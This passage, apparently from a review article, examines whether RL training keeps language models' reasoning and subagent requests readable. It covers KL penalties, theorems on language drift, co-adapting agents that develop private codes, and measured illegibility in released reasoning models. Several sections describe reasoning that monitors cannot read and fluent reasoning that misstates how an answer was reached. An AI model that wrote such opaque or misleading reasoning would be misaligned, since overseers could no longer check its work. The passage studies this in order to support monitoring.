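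The target is especially simple for verifiable rewards. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) shows that when rewards can only be 0 or 1, $\pi^*$ approaches what he calls the filtered model as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. The filtered model is the starting model with the incorrect outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. In his example, the starting model gives five outputs the probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their relative proportions the same.

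In the delegation example, the filtered model would almost always write the clear request and would write the shorthand about five times in a million. At exactly $\beta = 0$, the objective no longer selects among correct outputs, because every mixture of them has the same expected reward.

### Whole messages, single tokens and the size of β

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

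$$\ln\frac{\pi(d)}{\pi_0(d)} = \sum_{t} \ln\frac{\pi(d_t \mid d_{<t})}{\pi_0(d_t \mid d_{<t})},$$

where $d_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $d_{<t}$ is everything before it. The left side is the sequence-level charge before multiplication by $\beta$, and the terms on the right are per-token charges. If "kestrel" consists of two tokens, each with a starting probability of 0.001, a model that always wrote it would pay for 6.9 nats on each token, or 13.8 in total.

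The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually arrives at the end of the text, while programs spread the KL penalty across the tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) adds that the penalty therefore accumulates only where the model departs from the reference, so a change confined to a few tokens incurs little penalty. A private word in an otherwise ordinary sentence would incur a much smaller penalty than an instruction written entirely in code.

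The penalties in the table assume that the full sequence-level divergence is weighed against a reward between 0 and 1. Many training recipes use a different setup, so a published $\beta$ of 0.1 need not mean a penalty of 1.22.

Some recipes divide the KL penalty by the length of the response. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for materials science, uses a KL penalty to prevent language degradation and averages the per-token penalties over the text. Suppose the delegation is part of a 1,000-token response and the reward is not divided by length. The difference of 12.2 nats becomes 0.0122, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the shorthand would need only 0.0012 of extra reward to offset the penalty. Dividing the reward term by length as well largely removes this effect. *SmartThinker* (2026) gives a formula that does this for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that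 compares several answers to the same prompt.

The scale of the reward matters as much. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs, then used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for one summarisation task and 0.03 for another. With their scaling, a penalty of 1.22 equals 1.22 standard deviations of reward. GRPO also normalises rewards, as *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes, commonly by dividing them by their standard deviation within a group of answers. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers succeed and 0.3 when nine in ten do. A $\beta$ of 0.1 then acts like 0.05 or 0.03 on the original reward scale, so the penalty's strength changes as the model improves.

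The $\beta$ needed also depends on the starting model's ability. Dymetman calculates that an optimum with 90% correct answers requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Ziegler and colleagues found that the same $\beta$ sometimes led to quite different divergences when only the random seed changed. For some experiments they instead fixed a target divergence and let the program adjust $\beta$ to reach it, aiming for 10 nats on one story task. For a single prompt, a limit of 10 nats would let the model use "kestrel" about three times in four, but not every time.

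Finally, a training program can apply the penalty in a way that has no useful effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of including it when training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward pushes the model in the right direction on average, but adding it directly to the loss, which the program differentiates, produces a push that averages to zero whatever the value of $\beta$. In the paper's runs, adding it to the loss also made training unstable at several values of $\beta$.

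GRPO's loss includes a different estimate of the divergence. Shah and colleagues found that this trained stably, although it doesn't follow the true gradient of the sequence-level penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that penalizing each token separately leaves out the divergence that the token leads to later. The first token of a coded instruction makes the rest of the code more likely, but its penalty doesn't include the divergence of the tokens that follow.

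### Why ties make the case stronger for delegation

Korbak and colleagues write that staying close to the starting model almost always means giving up some reward. Delegation could be a partial exception, because many splits of a task lead to the same correct answer. When a familiar split and an opaque one earn the same reward, the penalty can favor the familiar one without reducing reward.

The penalty also has the most influence when several decompositions earn the same reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that rewarding only the final answer places no limit on how far a model's language can drift. With a penalty, the more such ties a task has, the more its final decomposition depends on the starting policy rather than on accidents of training.

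A penalty with a fixed reference also limits slow drift, such as the gradual shortening of a request to "LDN", better than pretraining alone. It measures every version against the starting policy, so a long series of small changes is penalized as much as one large change with the same result. This protection weakens if trainers keep updating the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that resetting it to the latest model $k$ times has roughly the same effect on the theoretical optimum as dividing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $k$.

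So far the subagents have stayed fixed, but a model that delegates to copies of itself may change as a reader as well as a writer. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, offer the closest formal model of that situation. A speaker sees a colour and says a word, and a listener has to pick the colour out. Any code in which each word stands for one colour succeeds, including one in which both players call the blue patch "purple" and the purple patch "green". The researchers subtract a KL charge from each player's payoff. The speaker pays for unusual wording and the listener for unusual interpretations:

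$$\tilde{u}_S = u_S - \lambda_S D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \tau_S), \qquad \tilde{u}_L = u_L - \lambda_L D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_L \,\|\, \tau_L).$$

Here $u$ is a player's ordinary payoff, $\pi$ its policy, $\tau$ the default use of the words and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The resulting codes succeed and resemble ordinary English. Jacob and colleagues used an algorithm first developed for agents that play the board game *Diplomacy* to compare the model with human judgements from four reference games. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those judgements, compared with 0.95 for a standard model of how people interpret each other. The experiment tests a theory of human communication, so it supports the mechanism but does not show that it works in trained delegation.

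A KL penalty could act on both roles of a self-delegating model in the same way if it covers the subagents' text as well as the parent's. If a subagent was asked to "add up the London payments" and added up the Paris ones, its response would be very unlikely under the starting policy given that request. The penalty would therefore penalize the changed interpretation even though the request looked normal. Freezing the instruction-follower, as Ahuja and colleagues did, is a stricter way to protect against such changes.

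Real training may not reach the optimum described above. After 2 million story continuations, the policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained still earned noticeably less reward than the best possible policy at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. Dymetman identifies a more serious problem, which is that a network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. In his small demonstration, nine of the 27 possible three-symbol sequences are correct, and the model is too simple to reproduce the filtered distribution. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on just one. The model had lost the starting odds between correct outputs even though the penalty was still in force. A very small $\beta$ may therefore fail to preserve those odds in practice even when the rewards tie exactly.

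The argument also depends on trainers using a penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the KL penalty the most popular way to restrain training on human preferences, but many researchers leave it out when training on verifiable rewards. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports experiments with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ set to 0, following an earlier claim that models perform better that way. *SmartThinker* notes that setting $\beta$ to 0 also removes the need to run the reference model.

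## The case that reward wears the starting meanings away

When trainers leave out the KL penalty, reward alone shapes the model's wording, and a verifiable reward depends only on the final answer. After a successful attempt, the update typically raises the probability of all the words before the answer, including any that contributed nothing or that only the model could follow. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this procedure does not guarantee that the text before the answer is valid.

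Some of their evidence comes from transformers, the type of network used in language models, that their group trained to solve mazes. The models wrote out the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving a path, so that a program could check each step. Some of the models learned from steps for a different maze but still found correct paths at a high rate. RL on correct paths then made these models more accurate, but their written steps remained mostly invalid.

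These steps had no valid meaning to begin with, and reward did not give them one. A pretrained model, by contrast, starts out producing text that people can usually follow. Kambhampati and colleagues regard this readability as a by-product of imitating human writing, and suggest that it might fade as models receive more RL on outcomes.

### What RL permits and imitation limits

Sullivan and Koller give the argument a mathematical form. Their model receives a prompt $x$ and writes reasoning $z$ and an answer $y$. Let $P$ be the distribution of what people would write in its place. They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

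$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\right].$$

This measure differs from a KL penalty in two ways. It measures distance from human language instead of from the starting policy, and it puts the human distribution $P$ first in the divergence, where the penalty puts the trained model. With $P$ first, it measures how improbable human text has become under the model. A model that writes like a person half the time and in a private code the other half has a drift of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If it writes like a person only one time in a hundred, its drift is 4.6 nats. Nobody can compute $P$, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown.

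The paper represents an RL run as a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model) whose expected reward never falls. Theorem 1 states that the drift of the last checkpoint has no upper bound. For any proposed bound, the proof constructs a checkpoint whose drift exceeds it.

1. For each prompt, take the reasoning that a person would be least likely to write, and attach the correct answer.
2. Imagine a model that always writes this pair. It earns the highest possible reward.
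3. Blend the two models, so that the starting model supplies a share $1/(n+1)$ of the output and the imagined model supplies the rest.
4. The blend earns at least as much as the starting model, so it qualifies as a later checkpoint. But nearly all human text now has only $1/(n+1)$ of its former probability, which adds about $\ln(n+1)$ nats of drift. Since $n$ can be any size, so can the drift.

If the starting model is right half the time, the blend with $n = 99$ is right 99.5% of the time and has drifted about 4.6 nats further. With $n = 9{,}999$ the extra drift is about 9.2 nats.

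The theorem shows that such a path exists, but not that training follows it. Any series in which reward never falls qualifies as a path, even one with a sudden jump that no training program would make. Sullivan and Koller accept that RL does not by itself cause drift, and they cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesise that drift appears when a task is new to the model, and they test this on small models. On a familiar task, sharpening is enough, because RL only has to make existing behaviour more likely.

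Theorem 1 also leaves out the KL penalty. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no text's probability at the penalised optimum can be less than $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its starting value, so drift can rise by at most $1/\beta$ nats. That limit is 10 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 1,000 nats when $\beta$ is 0.001.

Theorem 2 concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of written examples, reasoning included. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the examples come. Sullivan and Koller assume that the model's cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly it predicts the examples, never rises. Cross-entropy equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant, so the model never ends up further from $D$ than it began. To turn this into a limit on drift, they compare how probable each text is in human language and in the data. If the ratio of the two always lies between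 $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then for each prompt

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,D) + r_{\max}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\pi) + (r_{\max} - r_{\min}).$$

Every term on the right side of the formula has a finite limit. But if even one text is a million times as likely in human writing as in the data, the formula allows about a million nats of drift, so it offers little practical protection. Fine-tuning on examples written in a private code would also teach the code. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular fine-tuning run could drift more than an RL run on the same task; their two theorems compare worst cases. Fine-tuning examples include the reasoning and so restrict its wording, while an answer key restricts only the answer.

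### Does limiting drift cost reward?

The most pessimistic result, Theorem 3, is that raising any cap on drift allows a model to earn more reward. A perfect model, which always gives the correct answer, has infinite drift because it assigns zero probability to the other answers people sometimes give. The best model under any cap is therefore imperfect, and blending in a little of the perfect model would raise its reward. Since it was already the best model allowed, the blend must exceed the cap. Sullivan and Koller conclude that trainers can't make models easier to monitor during RL on frontier tasks without harming performance.

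The proof depends on a measure that combines reasoning and answers. By the chain rule for KL divergence, drift is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x)\big)\right]}_{\text{reasoning drift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z)\big)\right]}_{\text{answer drift}}.$$

Suppose people give the right answer with probability 0.9, whatever reasoning they have written, and the model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do. Its reasoning drift is zero. If it gives the right answer with probability $q$, its answer drift is

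$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{q} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{1-q}.$$

| Model's probability of the right answer | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| 0.999999 | 1.06 |

Drift rises without limit as the model becomes more certain, even though the wording of its reasoning stays the same. Capping drift can also reduce the reward very little. In this example, a cap of 0.60 nats lowers the reward by one part in ten thousand. A model that writes in code half the time has almost the same drift, 0.69 nats, so total drift is a poor measure of whether anyone can read the reasoning.

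Capping reasoning drift alone would not have the effect that Theorem 3 describes, because in the theory a model could reproduce human reasoning exactly and then always give the right answer, earning the maximum reward with no reasoning drift.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that a model's language has still drifted if it keeps the human reasoning but changes the answers that follow. On a task that people usually get wrong, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so a model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words in a different sense. In the ledger example, it might write "London 300, Paris 300, total 600" and then answer 500. An auditor who trusted those lines would have the wrong idea of how the model got its answer.

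The reply is convincing when the reasoning implies a wrong answer, but much less so when a person reasons correctly and slips at the end, because a model that avoids the slip uses the words in their ordinary sense. A model can also solve a hard problem by writing better reasoning in plain language. If people solve the problem once in a thousand attempts, and the model writes their correct solutions, in their own words, 999 times in a thousand, its drift is about 6.9 nats. That is ten times the drift of the half-coded model, yet a reader could follow nearly everything it wrote.

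Sullivan and Koller have not tested Theorem 3 experimentally, and they say they do not know how quickly the achievable reward rises with drift on real tasks. Requests to subagents are part of the reasoning, so Theorem 1 applies to them, but Theorem 3 does not show that keeping them readable reduces reward.

### The argument for outgrowing the prior

Some researchers doubt that a model should stay close to human habits. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare language models with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from human games and then improved through RL. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself, starting from random play, and became stronger. Han, Pari and colleagues suspect that pretraining on human text likewise leaves language models with habits of reasoning that later RL can't easily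 escape.

One test of the analogy used a 9×9 Go board. One agent learned by RL from scratch. Others learned to imitate games by the top 100 players, and some of these then trained by RL with a KL penalty. The agent trained from scratch won every game against the imitator that had no RL. It won 66% of games against the imitator trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, and 92% against the one with a coefficient of 0.5.

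This is better evidence against a strong penalty than against a human starting point. Han and colleagues say that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same best policy. The results for the two coefficients also don't show how much harm a far smaller penalty would do.

Their experiment with a language model also tests something narrower than the analogy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise vectors at right angles to each other. RL alone raised its score on new questions from 89% to 93%. When they fine-tuned it on questions with bare answers before applying RL, it scored 80%, because it had learned to answer without working through the steps. But both versions began with ordinary pretraining, and the more successful one kept writing out its steps, so the result is at least as much evidence for starting with a good policy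 as for starting without one.

Go is also much easier than language to learn from scratch. Its rules are exact, a computer can play and score games with little computation, and even two players who move at random produce a winner. Natural language, by contrast, has a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens according to Han and colleagues, so a model that chose tokens at random would produce a particular ten-token request about once in $10^{46}$ tries. Even in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), where chatbots bargain over a few books, hats and balls, there are more possible continuations at each step than in Go.

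Han and colleagues accept that RL from scratch on natural language is infeasible. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens, then transferring the learned reasoning to language. Although they argue against the human prior, they also say that unconstrained RL on a pretrained language model generally ends in gibberish that still earns reward, which is a reason to keep some constraint on wording.

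Delegation also differs from Go because no fixed rules determine what a request to a subagent means. A Go program can abandon human openings and still be playing Go, because the rules determine what a move does, whatever the players intended by it. If a model abandons human word meanings, people may be unable to check its requests.

Kambhampati and colleagues would accept that loss for a model's private reasoning. They argue that its purpose is to help the model reach an answer, so forcing it to look like human language needlessly restricts it. They suggest that models could reason in vectors that correspond to no word. But they make an exception for calls to outside tools, which must be in a form the tool can process.

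### When the reader learns too

A subagent that shares the caller's weights changes with every update, even though a call to it looks like a call to an outside tool. A calculator, by contrast, evaluates "120 + 180" the same way however long the caller trains. The request to the subagent therefore only has to make sense to another copy of the model.

Suppose a subagent understands "London total" 95% of the time and "LDN" 70% of the time. If the subagent is frozen, those rates stay the same and reward favours the longer request. If the subagent is also learning, each successful reading of "LDN" makes that reading more likely next time, and the rate may climb to 95%. The caller then loses no accuracy by abbreviating, and an even shorter form may become worth using. This mutual adjustment, called co-adaptation, could lead the pair to a private code.

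Researchers have practical reasons to train both roles. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a main agent and its subagents share one policy, and training updates both. The paper objects to fixed subagents, as used for Kimi K2.5, because they prevent co-adaptation, which it treats as a benefit. It also objects that if the updated model later serves in both roles, the main agent will be working with subagents unlike those it trained with. But the co-adaptation that improves teamwork could also make the requests harder for outsiders to read.

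*Deal or No Deal?* used a fixed partner for the opposite reason. It applied RL to one bargaining chatbot and froze the other, because updating both had made their language diverge from human language. The learning chatbot also got one round of imitation training after every four RL updates. Its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how poorly it predicts each word, still rose slightly, from 5.47 to 5.86. Taking the logarithm of the ratio, drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense increased by about 0.07 nats per word. The paper cautions that the rise may reflect different bargaining decisions instead of worse language.

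Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) measured co-adaptation more directly in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A speaker network described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick the right one. The researchers trained speakers alongside a listener that was also learning, then replaced that listener with people.

| How the speaker learned | Success with the co-trained listener | Success with people |
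|---|---|---|
| Reward only, using 100 arbitrary symbols | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Human captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people understood nothing of the code that worked best between the networks. Reward made the speaker that began with human captions more successful with its partner but less successful with people.

Some of that loss came from ungrammatical messages, which a reader would notice. To avoid this, Lazaridou and colleagues had another speaker choose from captions that people had written for the target picture. When RL changed only how the speaker chose, people did slightly better than the co-trained listener, 92% to 88%. When RL also changed the image-processing parts of both networks, the listener scored 96% and people 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could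 only guess, but the listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow. They call this pragmatic drift, which a reader could not detect from the wording.

Training with a frozen listener instead of co-training improved human understanding for three of the four kinds of speaker tested both ways and reduced it for one. For the speaker with a KL penalty, people understood 69% of descriptions after co-training and 75% after training with a listener that was fitted to human captions and then frozen. Most of the differences were five points or less, so some may be due to chance.

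The networks in this game were small, and the listener read only the speaker's messages. A subagent working on the ledger also reads its entries, where "London" keeps its ordinary meaning. That probably makes a new meaning for the word harder to learn, unless the subagent can tell from context whether it is reading a request or an entry.

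## How far reinforcement learning moves a model's written reasoning

Most RL on language models doesn't train a second model to read what the first one writes, and it doesn't directly reward the model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought. The same can be true of requests to subagents, but researchers have studied written reasoning far more, so it offers the best evidence of how reward affects wording. One view is that reward has little effect, because RL mostly sharpens what the starting policy already does.

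### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. At $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy, and at $k=256$ it is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all.

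Suppose a starting model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

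Another of their tests, which bears more directly on wording, used perplexity to measure how well the starting model predicted solutions written by an RL-trained model. These solutions were about as predictable to the starting model as the more predictable of its own. If that holds generally, RL selects from texts that the starting model would have written anyway, which people can probably read. But the test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions to each. Perplexity also averages over all a text's tokens, so it can hide a local change. In a 500-token solution, replacing one near-certain word with a one-in-a-million word raises perplexity by less than 3%.

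Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why RL might keep a model close to its starting point. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using RL without a KL penalty in some runs and supervised fine-tuning in others. At the same level of skill on the new task, the RL versions had kept more of their earlier abilities than the fine-tuned ones. In a comparison on the science questions, they had also moved less far from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to RL learning from the model's own attempts, which the model was already fairly likely to write.

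For rewards of 0 and 1, the argument has an exact form. If the starting model $p$ succeeds with probability $s$, Dymetman's filtered model $q$, which is $p$ without its wrong outputs, gives each correct output the probability $q(x) = p(x)/s$. Then $\ln(q(x)/p(x))$ is the same for every correct output, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{1}{s}.$$

No other distribution that is always correct is closer to $p$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, plain RL without a KL penalty reaches the nearest always-correct policy the network can represent.

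The formula also shows why sharpening is a weaker safeguard on hard tasks. A model that succeeds half the time needs to move only 0.69 nats to become perfect, while one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts must move at least 6.9 nats. This movement need not make the text less readable, because the filtered model keeps the relative proportions of the correct texts. But a real training run samples only a small number of those texts, so it may not preserve their proportions.

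Real RL runs also do not always reach the nearest perfect solution. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated that solution exactly for a toy task, sorting images of digits into odd and even, and a network trained to imitate it forgot less than one trained by RL. They measured retained abilities by scores on standard benchmarks, which are weak evidence of whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning. They also describe the behaviour of frontier-scale models as unknown.

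Other researchers dispute that RL only sharpens. Sullivan and Koller cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, for the finding that models can develop new behaviour under RL when the tasks are new to them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims, in its full title, that RL can take models "beyond the base model". Yue and colleagues themselves leave open whether a model trained with larger-scale RL would overtake the starting model. The two sides may partly be describing different tasks. Sharpening is enough for tasks the starting model sometimes solves, but tasks it almost never solves are the harder case.

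### Odd, illegible and misleading text

Complaints about models' reasoning often run together problems that need different tests.

Odd wording slows readers down, but they can still work out what it means and check the claim. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge.

Readers cannot check illegible reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the line "Ear illusions" between remarks about writing code in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The line has no discernible meaning there, even on a careful reading.

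A model can also write fluent English that misstates how it reached its answer. In the ledger example, it might describe adding up the London payments when it had copied the total from a note in the file. A reader can notice odd or illegible wording, but needs other evidence of what the model did to detect a misstatement. RL could therefore make written reasoning less truthful without making it harder to read.

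### Illegible reasoning in released models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models difficult science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six Claude models. The other four included DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made R1 and R1-Zero.

Jose divided a chain of thought into pieces of about 5,000 characters and graded the legibility of each, with higher scores for less legible text. A piece scoring 3 might contain some condensed phrasing, while pieces above 5 were hard to monitor. In one of R1's answers to a chemistry question, the score rose from 1 at the start to 8 near the end, where the text was mostly unrelated words in several languages with an occasional relevant term.

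Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, but all of them returned to clear language for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text. This points to RL as the cause, especially for R1-Zero, which went through RL without first being fine-tuned on written examples. The Claude models stayed readable, so training a model to reason need not have this effect. However, Jose suggests that they may have received less of this RL than the others, so they are weaker evidence that a model can stay readable after very heavy RL.

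Jose tested whether the illegible text helps QwQ by cutting the model's reasoning at the first piece that scored 6 or more, giving the readable beginning to a fresh copy, and having it answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%. Jose has also described the result as a 36% increase in incorrect answers. The two figures would agree if accuracy had fallen from about 68% to 32%, which is a loss of 36 percentage points and 53% of the original score.

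Jose's two accounts of the study also differ in emphasis. In the published abstract, Jose takes the lost accuracy as a sign that illegible passages contribute to performance. The other account includes a result that limits this conclusion. Among 100 answers by QwQ to each question, the correlation between legibility and correctness averaged only 0.061, so the model did about equally well with readable and unreadable reasoning. The abstract also reports more illegibility in larger models with the same kind of training, while the other account describes illegibility as mostly unrelated to size.

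The correlation is a better guide than the cutting experiment to how much accuracy a model would lose if its reasoning had to be readable. The experiment removed everything after the first illegible piece, including any readable steps, and also stopped the model from thinking for longer. Either change could have lowered accuracy even if the illegible text itself did nothing.

Jose considers three explanations: a hidden code, an accident of training, and vestigial tokens, which are words that RL rewarded because they happened to appear in successful attempts. The near-zero correlation counts against an efficient code, which should have improved the answers. Vestigial tokens fit both results fairly well, because a model could come to depend on familiar filler that gave it no advantage over ordinary sentences.

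### A controlled comparison on arithmetic

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of RL, so Sullivan and Koller ran their own training on three small models that had only been pretrained. The Llama and Gemma models had about 1 billion parameters each, and the Qwen model had 1.5 billion. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that is hard for models of this size. They trained each model with RL on correct answers and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, using five random seeds for each combination, for 30 final runs. Their listed RL settings include no KL coefficient.

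They estimated legibility by testing whether another model could see where the reasoning was heading.

1. The trained model writes its reasoning and answer to a problem.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
3. A separate model reads each partial text, without the original problem, and guesses the final answer.
4. The guess counts as a success if it matches the trained model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

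The readers were three small instruction-tuned models. For each cut, the researchers subtracted the readers' success rate on fine-tuned models' reasoning from their success rate on RL-trained models' reasoning, then computed the area under the curve of these differences. A negative area means that RL left the reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning did. A further test used the other four runs of the same model and training method as readers.

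| Model | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Area, outside readers | Area, other runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Differences in skill do not explain the gap. When Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, the areas for outside readers were −0.28, −0.18 and +0.01.

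Qwen was the exception because it could already do much of the task. Before RL, all the models went on to write and answer another problem after the first, and the scoring program counted only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time, but in another 41% of cases its first answer was right and its last was wrong. RL could raise its score to about 61% just by making it stop after the first answer, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of its improvement to 79%. The same calculation gives only 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so their gains to 23% and 12% required something closer to new behaviour.

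The sibling-run test suggests that this new behaviour differed from run to run. Llama models trained by RL were worse at following one another's reasoning than Llama models trained on worked solutions, and the same was true of Gemma. If all the runs had moved towards one shared dialect, their reasoning should have been easier for one another to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that even a monitor trained on the same data as a model may fail to understand it.

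The models' written reasoning was still far from gibberish. One problem asked what a groomer charges for a dog when the $100 price is discounted by 30%. An RL-trained Llama wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", then correctly gave $70 for the grooming. Another answer contained "2 - 25 = 23", with the two numbers in the wrong order. A Gemma model used "total" for the number of fish sausages, then added the chicken sausages to get the real total. These are mostly odd wordings, though some words no longer refer to the right thing. A person could follow nearly all of the reasoning, but an auditor checking it line by line would find false statements.

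The reading test can't distinguish such slips from a change in the order of the reasoning. The printed RL examples often restate the facts of the problem one by one before calculating, so a text cut halfway may reveal less about the answer even when every sentence is clear. The size of the effect is also hard to judge. If each tenth of the text counts as one unit of width, as the size of Qwen's +0.56 suggests, an area of −0.24 is an average gap of under three percentage points. All the readers were small models. The test also compares RL with fine-tuning rather than with the starting model, so Qwen's +0.02 means that the two methods left its reasoning about equally legible, though both could have changed it.

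Sullivan and Koller tested whether the written reasoning mattered by replacing it with reasoning of similar length from another problem. The RL-trained Llama models' probability of giving their original answer fell by around 0.6, so the models were relying on what they wrote, including the odd phrases.

### Reasoning that changes language

The change in a model's written reasoning is sometimes easy to see because the model stops using the reader's language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes RL experiments on GSM8K problems translated into Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Thai and Ukrainian. The researchers based the reward on the answer and measured the share of words in each script. As accuracy rose, the reasoning shifted towards the language that dominated pretraining, usually English, a pattern the researchers call Cross-lingual Collapse.

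| Model and language | Accuracy before and after RL | Words in the prompt's language before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3B, Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Japanese | 35.6% → 43.1% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
| OLMo 1B, Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |

In the Ukrainian run, the model switched to reasoning in English mostly between steps 100 and 250, when its accuracy also jumped. The researchers think the model occasionally tried English, succeeded more often when it did, and so became more likely to use it again. Where a model was already strong in the prompt's language, as Llama and Qwen were in Chinese and Japanese, English offered less of an advantage and the language of the reasoning hardly changed.

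In one sense this is what the sharpening account predicts, since RL drew on a skill the model already had. The example also shows that "staying close to the prior" can mean different things. Pretraining gave these models a general bias towards English, but their starting policy wrote mostly Ukrainian when given a Ukrainian prompt. RL moved the model towards the general bias and far from how the starting policy responded to Ukrainian prompts. The resulting reasoning was still readable to English speakers, but not to many of the people who had asked the question.

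Sullivan and Koller question whether language mixing counts as real drift, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation. For oversight, whether it counts depends on who has to read the text. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* that models switched languages in their reasoning but usually returned to the prompt's language for the answer, so a user who saw only the answer would not notice the switch.

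Wang and colleagues also found that restricting a model's reasoning to Latin or Chinese script raised accuracy by as much as 110% in some cases. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output mixed languages more than the models they came from. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the average mixing score rose from 0.07 to 0.23, where zero means a single language. The training examples may themselves have encouraged the mixing.

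### What makes the wording move

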